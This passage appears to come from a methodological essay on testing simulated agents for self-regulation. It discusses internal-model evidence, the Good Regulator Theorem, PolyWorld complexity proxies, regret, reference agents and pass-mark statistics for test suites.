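Such evidence can help a lot. Suppose, as before, that 9 regulating agents and 100 loops pass a suite, so about 8 per cent of those that pass regulate anything. If 90 per cent of the regulating agents and 10 per cent of the loops also pass an internal check, about 8 regulating agents and 10 loops remain, and the share rises to 45 per cent. This calculation assumes that loops that passed the suite are no more likely than other loops to pass the check.

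An internal model does not by itself prove regulation. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. It defines success as staying within a set of good states forever from at least some starting points. The blind loop meets this definition while its world is unchanged, and the theorem still holds because the beliefs may be trivial. An agent that circles past a plant every eight steps does, in a sense, contain a model of the plant's eight-step cycle, but this match between the two cycles is what makes its behavior a trivial survival loop.

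Internal measures are also proxies, and selection can exploit them. In PolyWorld, Yaeger measured the complexity of agents' neural activity with a formula from information theory. *Polyworld Movies* describes runs in which 80 per cent of the food lay in one large patch and the rest in a small patch behind barriers. The agents' neural complexity rose as they evolved to stay near the large patch and later to use the small one as well. But high complexity alone does not show that an agent is capable, because when Yaeger bred agents for complexity itself, their complexity tripled without leading them to the food.

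The comparison is imperfect because the later run used a harder world, where the food moved and a growing barrier gradually separated its locations. Natural selection had not done well in that world either, so the difficulty may explain part of the agents' neglect of food. The run is still a clear example of high complexity without useful behaviour. Internal measures, like hidden test suites, should therefore stay out of the search that produces the agents.

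### Agents that fail although they regulate

An agent that fails a test may still be able to regulate itself, because the change may have been beyond anything it could survive. A healthy freshwater fish, for example, maintains itself in a river but soon dies in the sea.

If no policy could have survived, the test is at fault. Regret accounts for this because it compares the agent with the best possible policy, so an agent that dies has zero regret if every other policy would have died too. The starting state also matters, since an agent may regulate successfully from some states and not from others. In the food world, a forager that starts with 2 units of energy and the nearest ripe plant two steps away will die by the time it reaches the plant, whatever its policy.

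A reference agent can also set too high a standard. If it knows the whole map and the regrowth times, it may survive where an agent with ordinary senses could not have known what to do. Comparing the tested agent with a second reference agent that has the same body and senses helps show whether it failed because it lacked information or skill.

An agent that fails a test after damage to its senses or body may still have the capacity being tested. Block distinguishes a disposition to behave in some way from the capacity to do so. A paralysed person cannot answer a question but has not lost the intelligence to answer it. Likewise, a forager that starves when its food sensor goes blank may still have a policy that would regulate its energy if the sensor worked.

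Good agents can fail a strict test by chance. If the suite has 59 worlds and allows no failures, an agent that fails in only 1 per cent of worlds has a 55 per cent chance of passing. With 181 worlds and up to four failures allowed, its chance rises to 96 per cent, while an agent that fails in 5 per cent of worlds still has less than a 5 per cent chance. A larger suite can therefore allow some failures without letting more bad agents pass.

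Designers could use these excuses to explain away any failure, which is another reason to fix the claim and the pass mark in advance. Researchers can also make a change gradually more severe and compare the point at which the agent fails with the point at which survival becomes impossible. In the food world, the blind loop eventually starves at any energy drain above 1 unit per step, while the forager survives any drain up to 2 units. No agent can last above 2 units, because it can reach a ripe plant at most once every two steps and gains only 4 units each time. The forager's death at a drain of 2.25 is therefore no evidence against it, but the loop's death at 1.25 shows that it survives only a narrow range of drains. The blind tour also survives drains up to 2 units, so researchers still need to test whether an agent with a wide range responds to its own energy.
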